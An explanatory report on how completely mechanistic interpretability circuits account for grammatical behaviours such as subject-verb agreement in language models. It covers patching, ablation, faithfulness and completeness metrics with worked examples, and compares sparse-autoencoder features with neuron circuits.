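# How complete mechanistic explanations of grammatical behaviour in language models are

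## What would it mean to explain a grammatical behaviour completely?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model of English gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The model learned this preference during training, when an automatic procedure adjusted its numerical weights (its parameters) to improve its predictions; no programmer wrote it in. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and alter a trained network's intermediate values to try to work out how it arrives at an output like this one.

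Researchers have traced parts of the machinery behind several grammatical behaviours, and they usually report what share of the behaviour the traced part accounts for. Most of this work studies open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, whose internals anyone can inspect, rather than the leading commercial systems. To know what a figure such as 80% leaves out, we need to specify what a complete explanation would contain, which is easier for grammar than for most other things language models do.

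### Three grammatical choices

In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used this rule to test neural networks. The network receives the part of a sentence before the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and has to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. This example is hard because the noun closest to the verb, "cabinet", is singular, so a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly predict "is". Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor, meaning that it comes between the main noun and the verb and differs from the main noun in number.

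Crude shortcuts often work on ordinary text. When Linzen and colleagues gave a network only the nouns of each Wikipedia sentence, in order, it still predicted about 95% of the verbs correctly. High accuracy on everyday sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the rule, and sentences with attractors are a better test. The language models of 2016, which used an older design, the LSTM, did worse than chance on the harder cases. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts that by 2019 even BERT, a small model of the newer transformer type, was close to perfect on the same task. That success did not show how the models do the task.

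Researchers use minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under study. For example, "The key to the cabinet" should be followed by "is", and "The keys to the cabinet" by "are". Since only the number of the subject has changed, any difference in the model's internal values must come from that change.

Filler-gap dependencies are a second much-studied phenomenon. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) gives the example "The bagel, I liked", where the verb "liked" seems to lack an object but readers understand that the speaker liked the bagel. The fronted phrase is the filler, and the empty place after the verb is the gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions work the same way. A typical minimal pair is "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man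 liked". A full stop is a good continuation of the first because "who" is already the object of "liked", while the second still needs an object, such as "him". Filler and gap can be far apart, so simple statistics over neighbouring words cannot capture the dependency.

Negative polarity items are words such as "any" and "ever", which in their most common uses need a suitable environment, roughly the scope of a negation. "No managers have had any luck" is acceptable, but "The managers have had any luck" is not. A negative word earlier in the sentence is not enough. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) includes the unacceptable sentence "The managers that respected no guard have had any luck", where "no" is inside the relative clause describing the managers, so its scope does not include "any".

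Grammar is a favourable test case. The model chooses between two forms, so researchers can measure how strongly it prefers one of them with a single number. They know the correct rule in advance, so they also know what information a mechanism must use. And they can generate as many minimal pairs as they like from templates. If explanations remain incomplete for grammar, there is little reason to expect more complete ones for behaviours whose rules nobody can write down.

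Negative polarity items fit this description less well than the other two phenomena. "Any" has no fixed alternative as "are" has "is", since "some" is only one of many words that could replace it. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore compare the probability of the item itself across the two halves of the pair. The rule for where "any" can appear is also less settled. An early theory held that "any" needs a context in which a general statement implies a more specific one, as "No student ate fruit" implies "No student ate apples". But questions also permit "any", and they lack that property.

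### From words to scores

The models in these studies are transformers, mostly decoder-only ones, which process each word using only that word and the ones before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, though OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4 or GPT-5. The outline below covers what this report needs, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the details.

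The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five tokens. For each token, the model looks up a long list of numbers called the embedding, which becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running total that every later stage takes as input and adds to.

The model alternates between two kinds of stage, attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each layer contains one of each. The attention stage consists of several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP stage works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron activates to some degree when the stream contains a certain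 pattern, then adds a fixed list of numbers scaled by its activity. Pythia-1B, an open model used repeatedly in this literature, has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. Its 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons each compute an output at all five positions in the example.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The relevant measure for agreement is the logit difference, which is the score for the correct form (here "are") minus the score for the incorrect one ("is"). It equals the difference between the two log probabilities, because the softmax divides the exponential of each score by the same total.

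In the example, the plural information enters at "keys", but the model makes its prediction three tokens later, at "cabinet", using only the residual stream at that position. MLP neurons cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head must bring it to "cabinet". Any explanation of agreement in a transformer has to include such a step.

Because every stage adds to the stream, the final logits break down into one direct contribution per head and MLP layer, as Ferrando and colleagues show. But listing the largest contributions to the score would miss components that affect it only indirectly. For example, a neuron that detects the plural at "keys" contributes nothing directly to the score at "cabinet" and affects it only through later components that use its output. To find that neuron, researchers have to intervene in the computation and measure how the score changes.

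### Interventions and circuits

In this literature, a component can be any part of the network that researchers can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron, or a pattern across many neurons. Its activation is the value it computes on a given input.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value while the rest of the model runs as usual. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that replacing activations with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average input they receive. They instead used the component's average activation over similar sentences. An average over singular and plural subjects, for instance, would erase the difference between the two and keep what they have in common.

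Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input, usually the other half of a minimal pair. A researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and stores the activation of one attention head. She then runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", replacing that head's activation with the stored one. If the model's preference shifts towards "is", the head was passing on the subject's number. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure with "The teacher" and "The teachers". Ablation shows whether the preference for "are" survives without the component. Patching is more specific because it shows whether the component's value can reverse that preference.

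A circuit is a subset of the model's components, sometimes with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. If they are right, the preference for "are" should survive when they ablate everything else and vanish when they ablate the circuit. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. Wang and colleagues studied how the small model GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found heads that supply the name "Mary" only after an ablation has disabled the heads that normally do so. A circuit without these backup heads can reproduce the behaviour and still leave out components that can contribute to it.

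We know in outline what a mechanism for agreement must do. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, list three jobs for a minimal circuit: register the subject's number, carry that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and promote the matching form. In the running example, something must represent "keys" as plural, an attention head must carry that information to "cabinet", and later components at that position must make "are" more likely relative to "is".

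It is not obvious from this list that the hardest part of the problem is identifying "keys" as the subject, as well as registering that it is plural. "Cabinet" has a number of its own, and it is the word at which the model predicts the verb. Linzen and colleagues likewise noted that success on their test requires the notions of both number and subject. A circuit diagram with an arrow from "keys" to "are" shows that information travels between them, but not necessarily why it comes from "keys" rather than "cabinet".

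### Four ways to fall short

Suppose that researchers have a circuit that does all three jobs. Their explanation can still be incomplete, and in more than one sense.

Most obviously, an explanation may leave part of the score unaccounted for. The circuit that Yao and colleagues built for Pythia-1B accounts for roughly four fifths of the logit difference, and they say that another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the signal. Published percentages measure this gap. A missing fifth might consist of many tiny contributions or a second mechanism of some importance, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

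An explanation may also fail to cover some sentences. Researchers usually discover a circuit using sentences from one template, and the model may process other sentences differently. When Yao and colleagues added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", their circuit lost about half of its influence. The model still preferred the correct verb as strongly as before, so other parts of the model evidently made up the difference. Testing the circuit only on the original template would not have revealed this.

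Researchers have also located components that they don't understand. In Pythia-1B, averaging out the first MLP layer at the subject badly damages the prediction of the verb. Yao and colleagues suspect that this layer constructs the representation of number, and they leave it out of their circuit, which covers only what happens once that representation exists. Marks and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, ideally ones that a person can interpret. The rewriting is imperfect, and the remainder goes into the circuit as an "error" component, which can have a large and well-measured effect on the score even though nobody knows what it represents.

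The model's mistakes may also lack an explanation. In Yao and colleagues' study, Pythia-1B prefers the right verb in both halves of about 95% of the test pairs. The failures are sentences in which the intervening noun differs in number from the subject, and Yao and colleagues suggest only that attraction is "perhaps" the cause. Explaining errors matters because they can help show what rule the model follows. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that models are not uniformly worse on difficult agreement sentences, which may mean that they rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics rather than a general rule. A circuit that seems to implement "agree with the subject" could therefore be doing something narrower that gives the same answers on the test sentences.

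Narrowing one of these gaps can widen another. The whole model, treated as a circuit, accounts for all of the score on every sentence, including those the model gets wrong, but it explains nothing. Marks and colleagues limited one agreement circuit in a 70-million-parameter model to 86 components so that they could label them by hand, and the circuit recovered about a fifth of the logit difference.

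## How are the completeness figures calculated?

The percentages quoted so far are ratios of logit differences. Researchers measure how strongly the model prefers the correct form, interfere with some of its components, measure the preference again and divide the result by a reference value. Papers differ in which components they interfere with, what they replace them with and which reference value they use, so two circuits that score 80% in different papers may not be equally good explanations.

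### The logit difference

Suppose that a model has processed "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a logit of 12 and "is" a logit of 9. The softmax function divides the exponential of each logit by the same total, T, so the natural logarithms of the two probabilities are:

log p(are) = 12 − log T

log p(is) = 9 − log T

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log T and leaves 3, which is also the difference between the logits. So Wang and colleagues, who subtract logits, measure the same quantity as Marks and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, who subtract log probabilities.

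A logit difference of 3 means that "are" is e^3, or about 20, times as probable as "is". At 0 the two forms are equally probable, and below 0 the wrong form is more probable. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can be 3 even when both forms are very unlikely.

### Faithfulness and the completeness score

Faithfulness measures how much of the preference the circuit can produce without the rest of the model. The formula that Marks and colleagues use needs the average logit difference, m, from three versions of the model:

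faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the value for the intact model, and m(C) is the value after researchers replace the activation of every component outside the circuit with its average. For m(∅), they replace the circuit's activations as well. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the intact model, 3.3 for the circuit alone and 0.5 for the fully ablated model, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 80%.

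Subtracting m(∅) removes the part of the score that the model would get without any information about the particular sentence. For example, a fully ablated model may still favour "is" over "are", which would usually be right on a test set with mostly singular subjects. If the set has equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, a fixed preference raises the score on half of the sentences and lowers it equally on the other half, so m(∅) should be close to zero.

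Some studies leave this baseline out. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on their task, and their circuit falls short of this by 0.46, so they conclude that it achieves 87% of the model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this ratio the "logit difference recovered". In the invented example it would be 3.3 / 4.0, or 82.5%, which is close to the figure calculated with the baseline. But an empty circuit would score 12.5% instead of 0.

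The completeness score applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. Researchers ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model running and measure how much of the preference survives:

completeness score = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the logit difference after ablating the circuit is 0.85, the score is 0.35 / 3.5, or 10%. The name is misleading, because a low score is good. It means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for both faithfulness and completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0.

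The two scores don't have to add up to 100%. If a model has two separate mechanisms and either is enough for the full preference, a circuit containing only one of them misses the spare mechanism but scores 100% on both faithfulness and completeness. If the model needs two parts working together, a circuit containing only one of them misses an essential part and scores 0% on both. We would need both scores to tell the two cases apart.

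A faithfulness score may cover only part of the network. A circuit's scope is the set of components and word positions it may draw on. Anything outside the scope keeps working during the test, so leaving it out doesn't lower the circuit's score. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness from layer 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

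### An older and stricter definition of completeness

In their 2022 study of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues used the word "completeness" for a much more demanding test. They required that the circuit and the model remain similar when one removes the same components from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the following "incompleteness score" should be small, where F is the average logit difference:

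|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

They illustrate the idea with a model that has two such interchangeable mechanisms, only one of which a researcher has found. If she removes it from both her circuit and the full model, nothing remains of her circuit, but the model still performs the task using the other mechanism.

The simpler completeness score would catch this omission too. Apart from the division, it is the strict test applied to a single subset, with K as the entire circuit. Faithfulness corresponds to an empty K. A circuit can pass in both of these cases and still fail for a subset in between. Suppose that one neuron registers "keys" as plural and that two attention heads, A and B, can each carry this information to "cabinet". A circuit made of the neuron and head A is perfectly faithful, since those two are enough. Its completeness score is an ideal 0, because without the neuron neither head has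 anything to carry. Only removing head A by itself reveals that the circuit omits head B, because the circuit then fails while the model still works through head B.

Nobody can run the full test on a circuit of realistic size. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets. They instead tested random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and subsets found by a greedy search, which built up K piece by piece to make the discrepancy as large as possible. The random subsets and the groups gave small discrepancies, but the greedy search found one of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) The subsets found by the greedy search usually mixed heads with different functions, and Wang and colleagues could not say why these subsets mattered.

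They also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, which made it slightly more faithful than the full circuit. Removing random subsets or groups of heads showed that it was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large discrepancies for both circuits. The agreement studies by Marks and colleagues and by Arora, Wu and colleagues use the simpler completeness score, which can be good even when a circuit is missing an alternative route like head B.

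### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues use two other percentages to summarise their Pythia-1B agreement circuit, which consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Both percentages use what they call the agreement gap, G. This is the log probability of the verb form that fits the original sentence minus that of the form that fits its counterpart, averaged over all minimal pairs. The order of subtraction is the same whichever sentence the model processes, so if the original is "The key to the cabinet", G should be positive there and negative on "The keys to the cabinet".

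Their calculation needs four values of G. The last column converts each into odds.

| Input and intervention | G | Preferred form |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, no intervention | +3.48 | the original's form, about 32 times as probable |
| Counterpart, no intervention | −3.48 | the counterpart's form, about 32 times as probable |
| Original sentence, circuit set to its average activations | +0.76 | the original's form, about twice as probable |
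| Original sentence, circuit patched from the counterpart | −2.29 | the counterpart's form, about 10 times as probable |

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with their averages:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 2.72 / 3.48 = 78%

Sufficiency measures how far patching the circuit moves the output towards that of the counterpart. They divide the movement caused by the patch by the movement caused by changing the sentence itself:

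sufficiency = (3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

The denominator for sufficiency is twice the one for necessity because changing the sentence moves the gap from +3.48 to −3.48. A patch that brought the gap to zero, making the two forms equally likely, would therefore have a sufficiency of 50%.

Necessity and sufficiency would be equal if each component added a fixed amount to the gap, this amount changed sign with the number of the subject, and the average activation were exactly halfway between the singular and plural ones. Under these assumptions, if the circuit contributes an amount a, averaging it out lowers the gap by a, and patching it lowers the gap by 2a. Dividing by 3.48 and 6.96 respectively gives the same percentage. In Pythia-1B, necessity and sufficiency differ by five percentage points, so the circuit fits these assumptions closely but not exactly.

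The "sufficiency" calculation doesn't test whether the circuit could do the job on its own, although the term suggests that it does. In both experiments, Yao and colleagues alter the circuit and leave the rest of the model running, whereas a faithfulness test alters everything outside the circuit. They explain that everything outside a circuit is difficult to define, especially when the "circuit" is a single component.

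Each percentage is 100% minus a completeness score. For a score calculated by patching from the counterpart, m(∅) is the gap after patching the entire model, which is the same as the gap on the counterpart, −3.48. The score is then (−2.29 + 3.48) / 6.96, or 17%, which is 100% minus the sufficiency. With average activations and a baseline of zero, the score is 0.76 / 3.48, or 22%, which is 100% minus the necessity.

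The completeness score depends on the assumed baseline of zero. When Yao and colleagues average out every component in the circuit's scope, the gap falls only to +0.58. If we take that as the baseline, the score becomes (0.76 − 0.58) / (3.48 − 0.58), or 6%. The same experiment therefore leaves 22% of the model's whole preference unaccounted for, or 6% of the part that the chosen scope can influence.

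### Log-odds scores and what the division adds

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, introduced a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks for testing methods that locate information inside a model. They patch one direction in the residual stream from one half of a minimal pair to the other and report a log odds-ratio:

log-odds score = log [ p(original form) / p(counterpart form) ] before patching, minus the same quantity after patching

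Both terms are agreement gaps, so the score is the numerator of sufficiency. For Yao and colleagues' circuit, it would be 3.48 + 2.29 = 5.77, so the patch changes the odds by a factor of about 320. Changing the sentence itself has a log-odds effect of 6.96, and 5.77 / 6.96 again gives 83%.

A log-odds score of 0 means that the patch has no effect, but no fixed score corresponds to the whole behaviour. Suppose patching a component scores 3 in each of two models, while changing the sentence has an effect of 4 in the first model and 12 in the second. The component accounts for 75% of the behaviour in the first model and 25% in the second, even though its score is the same in both.

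This limits what we can learn from the benchmark's own figures. One method it tests, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction in activation space so that replacing the model's value along it changes the output in the intended way. Averaged over tasks and layers, DAS scores 3.94 in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and 10.74 in Pythia-1B, while a random direction scores 0.03 in both, so the directions DAS finds clearly matter. But the smaller model chooses the right form only 62% of the time, compared with 86% for the larger one, so it presumably has weaker preferences for a patch to reverse. The larger model's higher score could reflect stronger preferences, a larger share of them in the patched direction, or both.

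### Scores above 100% and below 0

These formulas can give scores below 0% or above 100%, usually because some components oppose the correct answer. For example, a model might have a logit difference of 4 and a baseline of 0, with supporting components contributing +5 and opposing ones −1. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the contributions add up.

- A circuit with all the supporting components and none of the opposing ones has a logit difference of 5 and a faithfulness of 125%.
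- A circuit with only the opposing components has a faithfulness of −25%.
- A circuit with four fifths of the support and no opposition scores exactly 100%.

The last of these figures, a faithfulness of 100%, is the most misleading. The circuit leaves out some components that support the behaviour and some that oppose it, and their effects happen to cancel. A circuit can therefore reach 100% faithfulness with components missing. The completeness score can also mislead. The circuit with all the supporting components scores −25%, below the supposed ideal of 0, because the opposing components are still active.

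Real models contain such components. Five neurons in Yao and colleagues' circuit work against the correct verb form. Averaging out all five raises the agreement gap by 24.7%, so as a group they have a necessity of about −25%. Yao and colleagues kept them when pruning the circuit because they wanted it to represent what the model does.

Part of a component can score higher than the whole component. The attention head in that circuit has a necessity of 67%, while a single direction within its output has 71%. The remaining 255 dimensions have a necessity of −4.5% because averaging them out slightly strengthens the correct preference.

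Much larger negative values occur when a method selects a poor circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness for automatically found circuits that keep 5% of GPT-2's connections. The values are −0.12 for one version of Wang and colleagues' task and −0.85 for a version with three people, which means those circuits favour the correct name less than a fully ablated model does.

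Whether a score of 125% is good depends on what the researcher wants to know. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB* that some studies use faithfulness to find components that help the model perform a task, while others use it to find every component with an effect, including harmful ones. Their benchmark has a separate measure for each purpose. Both measures use a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line at 100%, and lower is better. If two methods find circuits of the same size that score 125% and 90%, the 125% circuit is better by the ratio but worse by the distance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance for explaining the full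 algorithm behind a behaviour, which is the aim when we ask how complete an explanation is.

The distance has its own weakness, described in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). A method that ranks components by the size of their effect will include strongly opposing ones in its circuits. Including them lowers faithfulness and worsens the distance, even though the method correctly identified parts of the mechanism.

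A small denominator can also distort scores. If a model barely prefers the correct form, with a gap of 0.05, an intervention that shifts the gap by 0.1 changes it by 200%. This is why Yao and colleagues left the earliest stages of training out of their ranking of attention heads.

### When other measures disagree

All these percentages are ratios of averages, so sentences with a large logit difference count for more. Suppose the model's logit difference is 10 on one sentence and 1 on another, and a circuit alone produces 9.5 and 0. The circuit's faithfulness is 9.5 / 11, or 86%, although the circuit explains nothing about the second sentence. If the model's logit difference is smaller on difficult sentences, such as those with an attractor, a circuit could fail on most of them and still have a high score.

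Accuracy gives every sentence the same weight but ignores the strength of the preference. If the model has a logit difference of 4 on every sentence and a circuit has 0.4, the circuit recovers a tenth of the preference but has an accuracy of 100%. Conversely, a circuit with a logit difference of 9 on half of the sentences and −1 on the other half recovers 100% of the preference on average but has an accuracy of 50%.

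The two measures can move in opposite directions within one model. Yao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.0% and an agreement gap of 3.21 in Pythia-1B after 2,000 steps, early in its training. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 94.8% and the gap had risen to 3.48, so the model was more confident on average but also wrong more often.

Neither measure accounts for the rest of the vocabulary. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, yet the average probability of the correct name is only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to many other words. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the giver again, the logit difference hardly changed, from 3.55 to 3.64, while the probability of the correct name rose from 49% to 59%.

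To compare entire outputs, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each word, one takes the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the circuit's, then averages these values using the model's probabilities as weights. The result is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. Two invented cases show how far it can diverge from the logit difference:

| | p(are) | p(is) | p(all other words) | Logit difference | KL divergence from model |
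|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 64% | 2% | 34% | 3.5 | |
| Its circuit | 0.64% | 0.02% | 99.34% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Model 2 | 2% | 0.1% | 97.9% | 3.0 | |
| Its circuit | 0.1% | 2% | 97.9% | −3.0 | 0.06 |

The first circuit perfectly preserves the grammatical preference but gets nearly everything else about the prediction wrong. The second reverses the choice of verb but reproduces the overall distribution almost exactly, provided the probabilities of the other words stay the same. Logit difference is the better measure for a study of agreement because it isolates the choice of verb. But a circuit can score highly on it without explaining why the model expects a verb at that point.

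## How much of subject-verb agreement do automatically found circuits recover?

Before transformers became the standard design, *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) and Lakretz and colleagues (2019) traced number agreement in LSTMs. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) then measured how much a transformer's choice of verb changes after patching a component from one sentence of a minimal pair into the other. More recent studies automate the search for circuits. A program scores every component, keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit and measures how much of the logit difference they recover.

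### How the search works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each component affects the logit difference, averaged over a set of minimal pairs.
2. Keep the k components with the largest effects.
3. Calculate the faithfulness and completeness score of this circuit on new pairs.
4. Repeat with larger and smaller values of k, and plot both scores against k.

The result is a curve, so a published figure such as "80% with 100 components" is one point that the researchers picked from it.

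The obvious way to carry out the first step is to patch each component separately. But in Pythia-1B, patching every MLP neuron at each of the five positions in "The keys to the cabinet" would take over 650,000 runs of the model for a single minimal pair. Attribution methods estimate all the effects at once. They use the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes as a component's activation changes. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that drives training, gives the gradient for every component:

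estimated effect = (activation on the counterpart − activation on the original) × gradient

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 at "keys" and 0.5 at "key", and that the gradient is 0.4. Patching in the second value should change the preference for "are" by about (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.4 = −0.6, so the neuron supports the correct form.

This simplest version, attribution patching, assumes that the logit difference changes in a straight line between the two activations, which is often false in a deep network. Marks and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten points between the activations. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) instead use a single backward pass and treat the network's nonlinear steps as multiplications by fixed numbers, which makes the gradient less noisy. They tested both attribution patching and RelP against real patching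 on the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

Even with accurate estimates, a search based on minimal pairs can miss components that matter. If a component has the same activation on both halves of a pair, its score is exactly zero, whatever it does. For example, a neuron that marks "keys" as the subject would score zero if it did so regardless of the noun's number. The search can therefore find components that encode the subject's number, but not those that identify "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the subject.

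The search can also miss duplicates, because patching either of two interchangeable heads may change little, giving both low scores. Some evidence suggests that agreement has such duplicates. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) used a different method, which looks for circuits inside individual attention and MLP blocks, and found none whose ablation substantially reduced agreement performance. It suggests this is because circuits in several blocks redundantly compute the subject's number.

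### A hundred features or 1,500 neurons

Marks and colleagues applied the procedure to Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, and tested four sentence structures:

| Structure | Input | Correct and incorrect verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
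| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the embeddings and, in each layer, on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE has 64 features per dimension of the activation it reconstructs, but on average only 3 to 215 of them are active on a given word. The search then ranks these features instead of the model's own components.

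Averaged over the four structures, fewer than 100 features recovered most of the logit difference. When Marks and colleagues ran the same search on neurons, they needed about 1,500 to recover half of it. The completeness scores showed a similar contrast, since ablating a few features eliminated the preference for the correct verb, while the same effect took hundreds of neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the comparison with RelP on three of the structures. Their neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful than those from integrated gradients, but the gap between about 100 features and about 1,500 neurons remained. The published version of Marks and colleagues' study also covers a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Yao and colleagues report that the agreement circuits in that model have fewer than 250 components.

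Marks and colleagues score the Pythia-70M circuits only from layer 2 onwards, so the embeddings and the first two of the six layers run normally throughout the test. When they drew the circuits, they found features in these early stages that detect the subject's number. In the test, the circuit therefore doesn't have to do all of the first job, registering that "secretaries" is plural, on its own.

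### The part that features miss

The circuits that Marks and colleagues found include error components for the part of the activations that the SAE features don't reproduce. According to the study's main text, this part accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations, though the detailed results include one attention layer at 17%.

Error components make the circuits look smaller than they are. A feature and an error component each count as one component, but a feature is a single number, whereas an error component contains everything the features missed at one position in one stage of the network. Marks and colleagues say this makes comparing error components with neurons unfair, and they also plot the scores without error components. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited damage, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, and even large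 circuits then fell short of full performance.

Their measurements of SAE quality suggest why the residual stream matters most. When they replaced an attention output with its reconstruction from features, the model's average loss on ordinary text (how badly it predicts the next word) rose by 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the layer. The rise was 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream. A rise of 0.58 means that the probability the model gives the actual next word typically falls by a factor of about 1.8.

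An online post about Gemma-2 2B, *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, reports that ablating the residual stream errors completely destroys performance on agreement across a relative clause. The errors may carry the number of the subject, or they could contain something the model needs to make any sensible prediction, in which case removing them would damage every task. Either way, a circuit that needs these errors to reach its score relies on something nobody has interpreted.

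### The circuit that people labelled

Marks and colleagues raised the score a component needed for inclusion, which left a circuit of 86 components that they labelled by hand. The circuit describes agreement across a relative clause and contains two routes from subject to verb. In one, features detect whether the subject, such as "athlete", is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features that recognise the start of a relative clause pick up this information, and attention moves it to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85% of its features with this one.

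A person can follow this algorithm, but its faithfulness is 0.21. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, with a baseline of 0, so that it makes the right form about 55 times as probable as the wrong one. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 would make the right form only about 2.3 times as probable.

Marks and colleagues don't discuss why 86 components recover a fifth of the behaviour when fewer than 100 recover most of it. One possible reason is that the larger figure is an average over four structures, and agreement across a relative clause may need more components than the others. Another is that some of the 86 components belong to the early stages that the test leaves running, so they increase the circuit's size without raising its score.

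The labels are also less certain than they look in a diagram. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers, recruited from an online group interested in AI safety, to describe features and neurons and rate how interpretable they were on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30 most important features for agreement across a relative clause averaged 62, while the most important neurons averaged 30. The raters often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns", which a study of agreement most needs to identify.

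### Why later neuron circuits are smaller

Arora and colleagues found that the contrast between 100 features and 1,500 neurons, which had seemed a good reason to train SAEs, depended largely on what the earlier studies had counted as a neuron.

Each neuron in an MLP stage has a fixed list of numbers. The stage scales each list by its neuron's activation and adds up the results, so every number in the output mixes contributions from all the neurons in that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Arora and colleagues mainly studied, each layer turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 output numbers. The earlier comparison used "neurons" to mean individual numbers in the outputs of the MLP and attention stages and in the residual stream. If three neurons carry the plural signal, three activations are enough to capture it, but in the MLP output the signal may be spread thinly over thousands of numbers.

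Arora and colleagues therefore made two changes:

- **They used activations instead of outputs.** This made the MLP circuits about 100 times smaller at similar scores. Arora and colleagues suspect that it works because the model applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, which encourages individual neurons to take on distinct roles.
- **They ranked the neurons with RelP instead of integrated gradients.** This closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

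With both changes, about 200 neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness scores, averaged over the same four structures. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and each counts as a separate candidate at every position, so the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of the candidates. In Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, activations again gave much smaller circuits than outputs and were competitive with SAE features. In the smaller model, using SAEs with about 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference.

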